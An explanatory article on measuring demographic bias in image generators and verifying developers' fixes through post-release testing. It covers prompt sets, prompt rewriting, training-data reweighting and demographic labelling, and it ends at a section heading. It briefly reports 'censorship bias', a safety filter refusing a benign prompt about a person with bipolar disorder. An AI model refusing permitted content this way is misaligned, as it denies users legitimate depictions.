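# Whether testing after release can verify fixes for bias in image generators

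## What bias in an image generator is, and what it means to verify a fix

An image generator is a model, or a product built on one, that makes images from a written prompt. Examples include the image tool in ChatGPT, Google's Imagen and the downloadable Stable Diffusion models. Developers train these systems on very large collections of captioned pictures (hundreds of millions, in the case of OpenAI's DALL·E 2), and the systems tend to reproduce the patterns in them. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, the prompt "an engineer" will mostly produce images of men. Training can also increase the skew. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites a case in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training set and about 10% of those in the output.

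Stanford HAI's 2023 policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* reported that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E produced stereotyped images whether or not the prompt mentioned a demographic group, and despite the countermeasures then in place. A fix is any change a developer makes to reduce a bias. Developers have announced fixes since at least July 2022, when OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to show more varied people. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data or code behind a fix, so the evidence that it worked comes mostly from post-hoc evaluation, which means testing a finished or released system by its outputs alone.

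### One prompt, many images

Most current generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a series of steps, each guided by the prompt. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, write this as $x = G(c, s)$, where $x$ is the image, $c$ the prompt and $s$ the seed, a number that determines the starting noise. Changing only the seed produces a different image. Reusing both the prompt and the seed reproduces the same image, which Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* presents as a feature for Imagen customers who want repeatable results.

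A prompt corresponds to a distribution of images, and bias is mostly a property of that distribution. One picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias, since a balanced generator would produce a man half the time, but a long run of them can be. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, generated 20 images of "a successful person" with DALL·E 3, and every one showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. If men and women were equally likely, 20 men in a row would come up about once in a million tries.

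Twenty images are enough to expose a default that extreme, but detecting subtler skews takes far more. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and made 200 images per prompt with each of five models. They dropped images with no people or with people of different genders, then used the remaining 2.3 million or so to calculate the proportion of men and women for each prompt.

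A single image can be objectionable on its own, for instance when a harmless prompt returns a sexualised picture. Whether that is an accident or a bias depends on how often it happens and to whom.

### Three kinds of bias

The most familiar kind of bias is a skew in who appears when a prompt is under-specified, meaning that it asks for a person, such as "a doctor", without stating sex, race or age. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 965 images and found men in 93% of those for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion and found men in 76.4% of 8,000 images overall, and in a majority (57.6%) even of those for historically female occupations.

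Images are skewed only relative to some standard, and changing the standard can reverse the direction of the skew. In the US, 92.1% of hairdressers are women. A generator that showed men in 22.5% of its hairdresser images would show too few men if the standard were equal shares, but too many if it were the actual workforce, since 22.5% is nearly three times men's share of the job.

A generator can also fail on a specified prompt, which states the attribute or fixes it through a historical or cultural setting. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene with the attribute left open, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite one. The open-weight model Qwen-Image produced a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it also produced a man in every image sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".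 In scenes where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, 97% of the images from the stereotypical prompt matched the prompt. Of the images from the opposite prompt, 54% matched it and 31% showed the stereotype instead.

These are not everyday failure rates, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept only those in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. The comparison within a scene is more informative, because the same model could depict the same setting correctly when the request matched the stereotype.

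Stereotyped depiction is harder to see in a tally, because it concerns how a person appears: dress, setting, role, posture, degree of sexualisation. Suppose a generator returns exactly as many women firefighters as men, and the men hold hoses while the women smile at the camera. The shares are even and something is still wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues measured this by requesting "a man" and "a woman" in the same job from the same seed, so that only the gender word differed. If $\phi(x)$ lists the visual facts that the request leaves open, such as gaze, activity and held objects, the depiction bias for an occupation $p$ is the average difference within pairs:

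$$\beta_p = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\phi(x^{w}_{p,s}) - \phi(x^{m}_{p,s})\right]$$

They also ran the pairs with no occupation in the prompt and subtracted that result, to separate the effect of naming a job from how the model shows women in general. Across four open models and 20 occupations, men were more often shown working, and women were more often shown idle or posing. The gap in posture was absent from plain portraits and appeared when the prompt named a job. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, although no prompt mentioned age. Adding a corrective instruction to the prompt, a common remedy for skewed shares, removed only 14–18% of the job-specific gap.

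Sexualisation is another form of bias. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a developer's published report on a product's risks and tests, OpenAI acknowledged that an early version sometimes returned suggestive images for harmless prompts, and that the problem was most noticeable in images of women. One example prompt was "two men chasing a woman as she runs away".

Smith and colleagues divide bias more finely, into six types. One is "censorship bias", where a safety filter blocks or alters content for some groups only. Their example is a refusal of the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo". This type is awkward for developers because a safeguard causes it.

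### Where a developer can put a fix

A developer can intervene in the training data, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the prompt before it reaches the model, or the finished image before it reaches the user.

DALL·E 2 shows how training data can both cause a bias and offer a remedy. OpenAI said in a 2022 post that it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the data so that the model would not learn to make them. To check the filter, its researchers trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, but it also had a stronger male skew. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy returned more men than women, and the filtered copy returned almost only men.

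OpenAI hypothesised that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filtering classifiers might themselves be biased. Either would make the filter discard more pictures of women. Caption counts were consistent with this, as filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

The remedy was to make some of the surviving images count for more. OpenAI's toy example has a dataset of half cats and half dogs and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of what remains, and counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For real data nobody wants to list every affected category by hand. OpenAI instead trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted each image by

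$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The researchers kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad categories the filter had thinned out. A strong one might have relearned the filter's exact rule. With the weights applied, the change in frequency shrank to about 1% for both "man" and "woman", and a model fine-tuned (trained further) with them behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the problem prompts.

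This result is limited because the fix aimed only to undo the damage from filtering and restore the balance of the unfiltered model, which already favoured male CEOs. The 1% figure also describes weighted captions, and OpenAI called it a proxy. Still, the comparison between the two GLIDE models is stronger than any an outside tester could make, because the models differed only in the filter, and someone testing a released product has no unfiltered version to compare it with. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filter itself, replacing some broad screening with narrower categories, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

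Fixes to the weights come after the main training. Among the methods that Smith and colleagues review, one fine-tunes the model with a penalty for departing from a target distribution of groups, and another directly edits the layers through which words influence the picture. Closely related methods keep the weights fixed and change the computation while the image forms. Chakraborty and colleagues used this approach for depiction. Their sampler uses the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions during the early steps, when the layout settles, and then switches to the prediction for the gender in the prompt. This removed 58–72% of the job-specific gap and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images.

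In prompt rewriting, a language model expands the user's short prompt before the generator receives it. This needs no access to the generator's internals, which probably explains much of its appeal. In Baum and Villasenor's example, a user types "a group of pedestrians" and the generator receives a longer text containing "a diverse group of pedestrians". The instructions for DALL·E 3's rewriter, as The Decoder published them, include the rule that people of a given occupation "should not be the same gender or race". Rewriting also serves purposes unrelated to bias. Google uses it to add detail and improve quality, and Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists it as on by default for Imagen 4. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic prompt into a finished image.

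A language model that interprets the prompt can add its own biases. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared eight recent generators and found more demographic skew in those that use such a model. When they removed its standing instructions for interpreting prompts, the text representation that guides the image linked neutral job titles less strongly to gender.

Finally, a filter can check the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring model that examines each output and blocks it if it violates policy. In DALL·E 3, when a classifier flagged an image as racy, the system generated it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag. Such filters can stop a sexualised image of a woman when the prompt only asked for her to be having a picnic. They are poorly suited to correcting skewed shares, such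 as too many male doctors, because they check one image at a time and a single picture of a male doctor doesn't break a rule.

### Four claims inside "the fix works"

A developer who announces that a fix works is claiming, at minimum, that *the measured bias fell*. This means that a score, computed on some set of prompts with some way of labelling people, improved after the change. But a better score can be misleading. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied an existing method, Fair Diffusion, to the stereotyped poses of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the summary score fell from 0.42 to 0.02, while the job-specific gap, counted without regard to direction, grew to 129% of its original size. The method had reversed some of the stereotypes, and the reversed ones cancelled out the others in the score. A better score also doesn't show whether the remaining bias is small enough to count as fixed. Smith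 and colleagues found that most studies name an ideal and report the distance from it without stating what distance would be acceptable, so any reduction can be taken as achieving fairness.

A developer's customers care more about a second claim, that *the bias fell in the product as people use it*. People can use the same model through several interfaces. OpenAI noted that DALL·E 3 had different safeguards in ChatGPT and in the API (which programmers use to call the model), and could give different results. Results can also depend on how a prompt is worded. Baum and Villasenor found that the rewriter added diversity to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people".

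Another claim to verify is that *nothing else got worse*. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. This was a case of overcorrection, where a fix adds diversity that the prompt or the facts rule out. Smaller problems are easier to miss, such as early versions of DALL·E 3's rewriter sometimes adding people to scenes that had none. Smith and colleagues want every test of a fix to cover image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, performance on unfamiliar concepts and side effects, as well as the bias itself.

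The last condition is that *the fall in bias lasts*. Developers often replace models, and a test result applies only to the version tested. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found no steady improvement across the Stable Diffusion generations. The widely used SDXL had a higher gender skew than both the older SD 1.5 and the newer SD 3 Medium. Sometimes developers retire the tested system. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI set 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

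### Passing the test with the association intact

All four claims are about outputs, so they can be true even if the model keeps the association it learned, say between "engineer" and "man". Prompt rewriting, for example, doesn't change the model's weights. The generator produces a woman engineer because the rewritten prompt contains the word "woman". When the rewriter adds nothing, the old default returns, as it did with Baum and Villasenor's 20 successful people, who came from rewritten prompts that mentioned no ethnicity, gender or age.

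*BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the association between occupation and gender inside the model. It generated 100 face photos for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then mapped which parts of each image responded most to the occupation word and which to the gender word. It scored the overlap between the two regions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The debiasing method Fair Diffusion cut the difference between the shares of men and women from 0.59, roughly an 80–20 split, to 0.14, but the overlap rose slightly, from 0.363 to 0.393. *BiasMap*'s own method cut the overlap to 0.215 but left the difference in shares at 0.48.

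The two measures clearly give different results, but it is less clear that the overlap captures a stereotype. In a photo of a face, "architect" and "gender" may both be associated with the face for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, and the measure does not distinguish a link to men from a link to women. The argument from prompt rewriting is stronger because it does not depend on a theory of how the model works internally.

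How much the learned association matters depends on who is using the generator and how. A teacher who types "a doctor" into a chat product and gets a reasonable mix of people has no reason to care about the weights. The association matters more to people whose requests the fix does not cover. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair, so a user who specifies one attribute can still get the model's defaults for the others. Programmers who use Imagen can turn off Google's rewriter, which also removes any correction it was making. Someone who runs an open model at home has only the weights, so they don't get a fix that the developer built into its own website.

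## Choosing the prompts: what an evaluation set asks and leaves out

The results of an evaluation after release depend on which prompts the tester chooses. Nobody can test every request that users might type, so the tester picks a few hundred or a few thousand to represent the rest. If a bias appears only for requests unlike those, the tester won't find it or learn whether a fix removed it.

### From a template to a prompt set

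Testers usually start with a template, a prompt with a blank in it, such as "a photo of a [occupation]". They fill the blank from a list of jobs or traits and generate many images for each entry. Because only one word changes, a large difference between the images for "nurse" and those for "pilot" must come from that word.

A careful tester also varies the wording, since even changing "rich people" to "a group of rich people" can alter the result. Each added wording requires another set of images. With 146 jobs, five wordings and 20 images per prompt, one round takes 14,600 images, and a before-and-after comparison takes twice that.

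The kind of prompt determines what a tester can detect. Under-specified prompts reveal a generator's defaults. Specified prompts show whether the generator can depart from those defaults on request, and whether a fix interferes with requests that were already clear. A developer who tests only "a doctor" could release a fix without noticing that it makes the generator worse at depicting "an elderly Japanese doctor".

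Contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person", help distinguish a general default from an association. If 90% of the people generated for each prompt are white, the generator defaults to white people. If 90% of the rich people but only 10% of the poor people are white, the generator associates race with wealth. Pooling the results would hide that association, because the combined share is 50%.

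Prompts for two people show who gets which role in a single picture. They can also show whether describing one person changes how the other is drawn. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card gives an example in which a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her race. Describing him as African had no such effect.

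### An early large test: Stable Bias

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, applied the template method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, which were current in early 2023 but are now old. They tried several openings, including "Close up of", and chose "Photo portrait of a" because it gave the most realistic results. One set of prompts named 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and specified nothing else about the person. The list is thorough but artificial, since few people want a portrait of a "data entry keyer". Another set named no job and combined 4 gender phrases with 17 ethnicity phrases to make 68 prompts, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work".

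Luccioni and colleagues used the identity prompts to analyze the occupation images because they didn't want to assign a race or gender to people who don't exist. A program sorted 2,040 identity images into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and the researchers then checked which cluster each occupation image belonged to. Forty percent of the occupation images belonged to one cluster, whose identity images came largely from prompts for white men or for people of unstated gender.

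They also divided the occupations into fifths by the share of women in the US workforce. In the middle fifth, women hold 47% of the jobs. For those occupations, clusters associated with the word "woman" accounted for 32% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% from DALL·E 2. Black workers make up 22% of the workforce in the fifth of occupations where they are most common. For those occupations, clusters associated with "Black" accounted for 17%, 16% and 4.5% of the images from the same three systems.

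DALL·E 2 did worst even though OpenAI had announced its diversity fix in July 2022, months before the study began. This suggests the fix failed but doesn't prove it, because Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL·E 2 only through its API. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering or filtering their prompts, or even whether they were testing the same model from one day to the next.

The study covered gender and ethnicity in job portraits, using North American categories. It listed age and visible signs of religion among the things still to test.

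### What occupation prompts miss

Adding one emotion word to a prompt can change the age, race and gender of the people generated. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used the template "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing". They wrote seven versions, six naming an emotion and one naming none, and collected 1,000 faces per version from each of eight downloadable models, 56,000 in all. Averaged over the models, people aged 20–39 made up 80.3% of the faces when the prompt named no emotion and 40.4% when it said "angry", while the share aged 40–59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Disgusted" raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. All four negative emotions increased the share of men.

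The shift in age is probably real, and not a result of the age-estimation program mistaking scowling young faces for older ones. Wei and colleagues checked the program on faces generated with a stated age and sex, separately for each emotion, and it rarely confused young, middle-aged and old faces.

Near-synonyms such as "sad" and "unhappy" gave similar results, but the language of the prompt greatly affected Kolors, a Chinese model. It produced 46.2% women from the neutral prompt in English and 0.3% from a Chinese version that was also gender-neutral, so testing it only in English would have made it look nearly balanced. Three other Chinese models showed no such drop.

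A person's sex can also affect the rest of the picture. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) assembled about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they specified a man, a woman or neither. They took most of the prompts from existing image captions, which are less stiff than templates. They ran the prompts on three early versions of Stable Diffusion, with the same seed for all three images in a set.

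Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared about equally often for men and women, but details the prompt didn't specify, such as clothing, surroundings and background, differed. With captions from one photo collection, 89% of the detections of "family" came from the prompts for women, and 91% of the detections of "baseball team" came from the prompts for men. Images for "person" also resembled those for "man" more than those for "woman" in every dataset and model, though the gap was small (0.820 against 0.805 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one similarity scale, where 1 means identical).

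Counting men and women would miss all of this, though not all of it matters. Wu and colleagues note that an association between women and dresses may be harmless while one between women and kitchens may not be. Their method measures both but doesn't distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones.

Some biased images contain no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked three models (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and SDXL) for pictures of five products, first without specifying a buyer and then for eight kinds of buyer defined by age, sex or ethnicity. One prompt was "car for women, one product only, no people". They made 20 images per prompt with each model, 2,700 in total. All 20 of Imagen's cars for women were red, and all 20 of its cars for men were charcoal grey. All 20 of GPT Image-1's cups for elderly people were sippy cups.

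Choi and colleagues also measured how much each set differed from the images for the plain prompt, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of colours, shapes and other features. The average was 0.328 for elderly buyers and 0.323 for women, but 0.235 for middle-aged buyers and 0.261 for white buyers. They conclude that supposedly neutral products lean towards middle-aged and white people. Another explanation is that "for middle-aged people" carries little information about how a cup should look, so adding it changes little, though this doesn't explain the 20 red cars as easily.

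In the same study, SDXL had the lowest score, meaning it departed least from the plain prompt, but 12% of its images included people or extra objects against instructions. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a failure to follow the prompt rather than fairness.

The two-person test is the most relevant to fixes, because it involves a product that looked almost fair under standard prompts. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, had DALL·E 3 draw people in 20 stereotypically male jobs and 20 stereotypically female ones, first alone and then in pairs with one job of each type. Every combination in both left–right orders makes 800 paired prompts. Human labellers recorded each person's apparent gender, and the score compares the people who match their job's stereotype with those who don't:

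$$SS = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{match}} - n_{\text{mismatch}}}{n_{\text{match}} + n_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

A generator that assigned gender without regard to the job would score about 0 overall.

| Score in Wan and Chang's test | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | −30.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Two people | 49.7 | 45.0 | 47.4 |

The overall score of 10 for single portraits looks close to fair only because it averages two large scores with opposite signs. The score of −30 for male-stereotyped jobs means that 65% of the people shown were women, and the score of 50 for female-stereotyped jobs means that 75% were women. DALL·E 3 therefore showed mostly women in both kinds of job. In the paired pictures, about 75% of the people in male-stereotyped jobs were men, compared with 35% in the single portraits. There were only three single portraits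 per job, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A plausible explanation is that the product's prompt rewriting worked on lone professionals and not on pairs, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Wan and Chang also report that over 74% of the images showed occupational bias, but the rise in the score is better evidence. If the 74% includes every image where at least one person fits the stereotype, it is no higher than chance, since assigning the two people's genders at random would produce such an image 75% of the time.

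As a simple fix, they then added a sentence to the prompt saying that people of any gender can hold either job. For the five most stereotyped jobs of each type, the score fell from 92 to 26, which is still a clear stereotype. For pairs that differed in rank, such as a manager and an assistant in the same field, it fell from 19 to −11, a mild skew in the opposite direction.

### Programs that propose biases to test

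Each of these gaps was found because a researcher thought of it, and several groups have tried to automate that step. In *OpenBias* (2024), a language model reads a list of captions and proposes biases that might arise, for instance in the gender of a chef or the colour of a car. The generator then makes images from the captions, and a program that answers questions about pictures measures how strong each bias is.

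Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt. The language model GPT-3 lists the ways in which the images might be biased and writes altered prompts for each. For "a computer programmer", it might write one prompt for a male programmer and one for a female programmer. The generator makes 48 images per prompt, and a question-answering program describes them in words. If $w_i$ is how often word $i$ comes up for the original prompt and $w'_i$ how often it comes up for an altered one, the similarity of the two sets is

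$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w'_i)}$$

The similarity runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical frequencies). Suppose it is 0.8 for the male version and 0.4 for the female one, so the original images lean male. The bias score is the average distance of these values from their mean, divided by the largest distance possible. Here that is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. Equal similarities give a score of 0, which Chinchure and colleagues interpret as low bias. The score would also be 0 if the original images resembled neither version.

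These programs widen the search but can miss many biases. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias reached 31.1% accuracy at detecting biases, compared with 91.6% for AutoDebias. The comparison comes from a competitor and uses that competitor's benchmark, so it may well overstate the gap.

*MineTheGap* (2025) searches for prompts that lead to biased images. One prompt it found was "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket." OpenBias identified the type of animal and the material of the basket as possible biases, then reasonably discarded both because the prompt had already specified them. As a result, OpenBias missed the bias that MineTheGap had flagged.

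People still have to supply the starting captions or prompts, check the language model's proposals and decide which biases matter. Chinchure and colleagues wrote the questions for common attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity by hand. Their definition of bias also covers harmless regularities, so someone has to separate patterns in whether programmers wear glasses from patterns in their sex. A language model will probably propose biases that people have already written about, and human testers are least likely to forget those.

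### When test prompts don't match training captions

The choice of prompts also affects claims about where a bias came from. A model amplifies a bias if its images are more skewed than its training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify gender skews in occupations considerably, but that much of the effect came from differences between training captions and test prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, while prompts such as "an engineer" don't. When they accounted for such differences, the amplification shrank drastically.

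A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model is trained on 100 captioned pictures of engineers, 25 of them women. Because people tend to mention what seems unusual, 16 of the women are captioned "female engineer" and everyone else is captioned "engineer". Women appear in 9 of the 84 pictures captioned "engineer", or 11%, so a model that learned these captions perfectly would produce 11% women for the prompt "engineer". That is less than half the share of women in all 100 pictures, but the same as their share in the pictures whose captions match the prompt.

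This affects the choice of fix, but it doesn't excuse the output, since the user gets 11% women either way. In the example, a developer who blamed the model for amplifying the skew would try to fix the wrong thing, because the skew was already in the plain captions.

### Is DALL·E 3 biased towards women or men?

In its 2023 system card, OpenAI reported that the people in images from an early trial of DALL·E 3 tended to be "primarily white, young, and female". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared DALL·E 3 with its successor and found that DALL·E 3 showed men in 86% of its images of individuals. Taken as before-and-after measurements, these findings would suggest that a fix had replaced a female skew with a large male one.

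The prompts had changed, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The 2023 images came from prompts chosen by a small group of early users, and many of those prompts may have specified a woman. For the 2025 test, OpenAI wrote under-specified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" and sampled each 20 times. Within that test, the share of men also varied with the kind of prompt, falling to 61% when the prompts described groups.

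The system had also changed, because after seeing the trial results OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe more varied people. The early users had a prototype with the old rewriting instructions, and the 2025 figure is for a later version.

Wan and Chang's scores for single portraits work out to 70% women across the 40 jobs. Half of those jobs were stereotypically female, but women were also the majority in the other half.

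Each of these figures describes one version of the product on one set of prompts, not DALL·E 3's bias in general. To find out how much of the difference between 2023 and 2025 came from changes to the system, someone would have had to run the same prompts on both versions.

### Known prompts and held-out prompts

Reusing the same prompts makes versions comparable, but it also lets a developer tune a fix to those prompts. OpenAI built its internal DALL·E 3 evaluations partly so that staff could improve the safeguards in repeated rounds. The prompts came from the early trial, along with synthetic ones written by GPT-4. This is a sensible way to develop a fix, but each round of adjustment makes the score on those prompts a worse guide to results on other prompts. Even without any cheating, if staff try ten versions of a fix and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead will be luck with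 those prompts.

A bigger problem is that developers can tune a product to a familiar *kind* of prompt. DALL·E 3's rewriter had an explicit rule about people of a given occupation, and most templates test occupations. A product could pass every occupation prompt and still return 20 white men for "a successful person".

The standard remedy is to withhold some prompts from the developer until the fix is finished. If a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from a large pool and none of them fails, the failure rate in the pool is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because with a higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would include at least one failure. The limit is 3% for 100 prompts and 1% for 300.

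The calculation applies only to the pool. Holding out 30 of 146 occupations tests whether a fix carries over to new occupations, but not whether it carries over to moods, pairs of people, products or prompts in Chinese. To test those, the tester has to hold out whole categories of prompts.

Held-out prompts are no longer held out once a developer learns which ones failed and fixes those cases. When outsiders test a hosted product, they send every prompt to the developer's servers, so they can be sure a set is secret only until they first use it.

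## Labelling the people in generated images

To report that 75% of a generator's doctors are men, a tester has to decide which pictures show men. The labeller is the person or program that assigns a perceived sex, race, age or skin tone to each image. Few researchers want to label 14,600 images by hand, so the labeller is usually a program, and its mistakes end up in the results. When a tester is verifying a fix, the number of mistakes often matters less than whether they stay the same when the generator changes.

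### What a label records

A generated face belongs to no real person, so the label "woman" can only record how the figure looks to the labeller. Researchers can't check the label by asking about sex or race, as they could with the subject of a photograph. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) states that its labels for people in videos describe only perception, because appearance can't establish anyone's gender or race. Wei and colleagues similarly write of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces.

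Most tests of bias should count how the people in generated images are perceived, because someone who sees a generated picture of a doctor has only the appearance to go on. But this makes a labeller's accuracy hard to define. As a substitute for the truth, testers use either the prompt, checking whether images generated from "a young Asian woman" are labelled that way, or the agreement of several people.

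Checking labels against the prompt confuses the labeller's errors with the generator's. If the prompt asked for an Indian man and the label is "Latino", either program could be wrong. Wei and colleagues noticed that some models, including Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew "Indian" people who closely resembled their "Latino" ones.

Naming a group in the prompt probably also produces images that are unusually easy to label. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted images from DALL·E and FLUX by gender. They agreed closely, which they attributed mainly to the stereotypical way the images depicted men and women. They disagreed more about the images from FLUX, which showed more varied people. A fix that makes depictions less stereotyped could therefore make people harder to label.

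### Classifiers, matching models, vision-language models and people

A face classifier is a program trained on photographs that people have labelled. A detector finds and crops each face, and the classifier assigns it the most likely category. FairFace and DeepFace are two common classifiers.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The tester supplies phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and uses the phrase with the highest score as the label. This method needs no special training, but it always picks one of the phrases, even when none fits.

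A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so a tester can ask about almost anything, including clothing and activity. People can answer the same questions, but more slowly.

Most published studies use programs to label the people in generated images. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues tests of gender bias from nine leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of the 28 entries that rely on a perceived gender, 17 used a classifier (CLIP in at least seven cases), eight used a model that captions images or answers questions about them, and only two used human labellers.

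For binary gender, the best programs now make few errors on clear faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tested three programs on images from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Each prompt gave everyone in the picture the same race and gender, as in "a group of three Black women". Discarding images with the wrong number of faces left 1,832 faces with known labels. CLIP matched the prompted gender 99.9% of the time, FairFace 99.7% and DeepFace 92.7%. For race, which was divided into four categories, FairFace scored 95.7%, CLIP 95.3% and DeepFace 87.7%.

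Those scores depend on the images and categories as well as the program. In *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which used a different set of portraits, CLIP also labelled gender perfectly but did poorly on race.

Vision-language models also label gender more accurately than race, and the gap is very large when the race categories are finer. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, LLaVA, was right about gender 96% of the time and about race 56% of the time on real photographs from the dataset behind FairFace. It correctly labelled 99% of East Asian faces and 89% of Black faces, but only 24% of Latino, 22% of Middle Eastern and 8% of Southeast Asian faces.

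Combining models helps, partly because it removes hard cases. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three vision-language models to label photographs, trained a classifier on the images on which the models agreed, and reached 87.4% accuracy on race.

Human labellers don't agree perfectly either. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labelled images from DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4. Their agreement was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although they could choose "ambiguous" or "other/unknown" for difficult cases.

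Programs are less reliable on subtler features of an image. When Dai and colleagues had people and two vision-language models rate the same images, the ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age. For other types of bias, the correlation was 0.51 with one model and 0.60 with the other. People rated one image, of someone driving a golf cart at a resort, 4.25 on average, while the model Qwen3-VL rated it 0. Evidence that a fix changed who appears in images is therefore usually stronger than evidence that it changed how stereotypically people are shown.

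### Who the categories leave out

FairFace labels every face male or female, so a test that uses it can't detect that a generator never depicts androgynous people, or confirm that a fix corrected the omission. Human labellers can have more options. Annotators for the Sora study could choose "Other" or "Can't answer", and each label was the majority view of three people.

Testers often drop or merge the racial categories that labellers confuse. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Middle Eastern and Latino people. Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group, "Others". Under that scheme, a generator could replace all its Indian people with Latino people and its results wouldn't change. The test could verify a fix meant to show more Latino people only through the total for "Others".

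Wei and colleagues argue that a better classifier wouldn't help because the faces are ambiguous. They showed 300 generated faces to each of 19 people, who identified 96% of Asian faces, 97% of Black faces and 89% of white faces. Participants labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and split Latino faces almost equally between "Latino" and "Middle Eastern".

Nineteen volunteers recruited through acquaintances can't show how well people in general distinguish these groups, and raters from Mexico or Iran might do better. Generators may also draw Latino and Middle Eastern faces badly, which would itself be a bias. But LLaVA also scored low on real faces from these groups, which suggests that bad drawing isn't the whole explanation.

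Some people in generated images never get a label. Wei and colleagues replaced any image in which their program found no face. For "fearful", they replaced 29.1% of the images from the model Wan2.1 and 20.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, often because hands covered the face. The same step excluded cartoons. Even the researchers who labelled by hand had trouble with surgical masks, space helmets and figures seen from behind.

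Missing labels distort a comparison if they affect one group more than another. Suppose a generator draws 100 male and 100 female firefighters, and visors hide the faces of 60 men and 20 women. The labeller counts 80 women among 120 visible faces, or 67%. If the next version draws everyone without a visor, the measured share of women falls to 50%, although the true share was 50% in both versions.

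### Skin-tone scales

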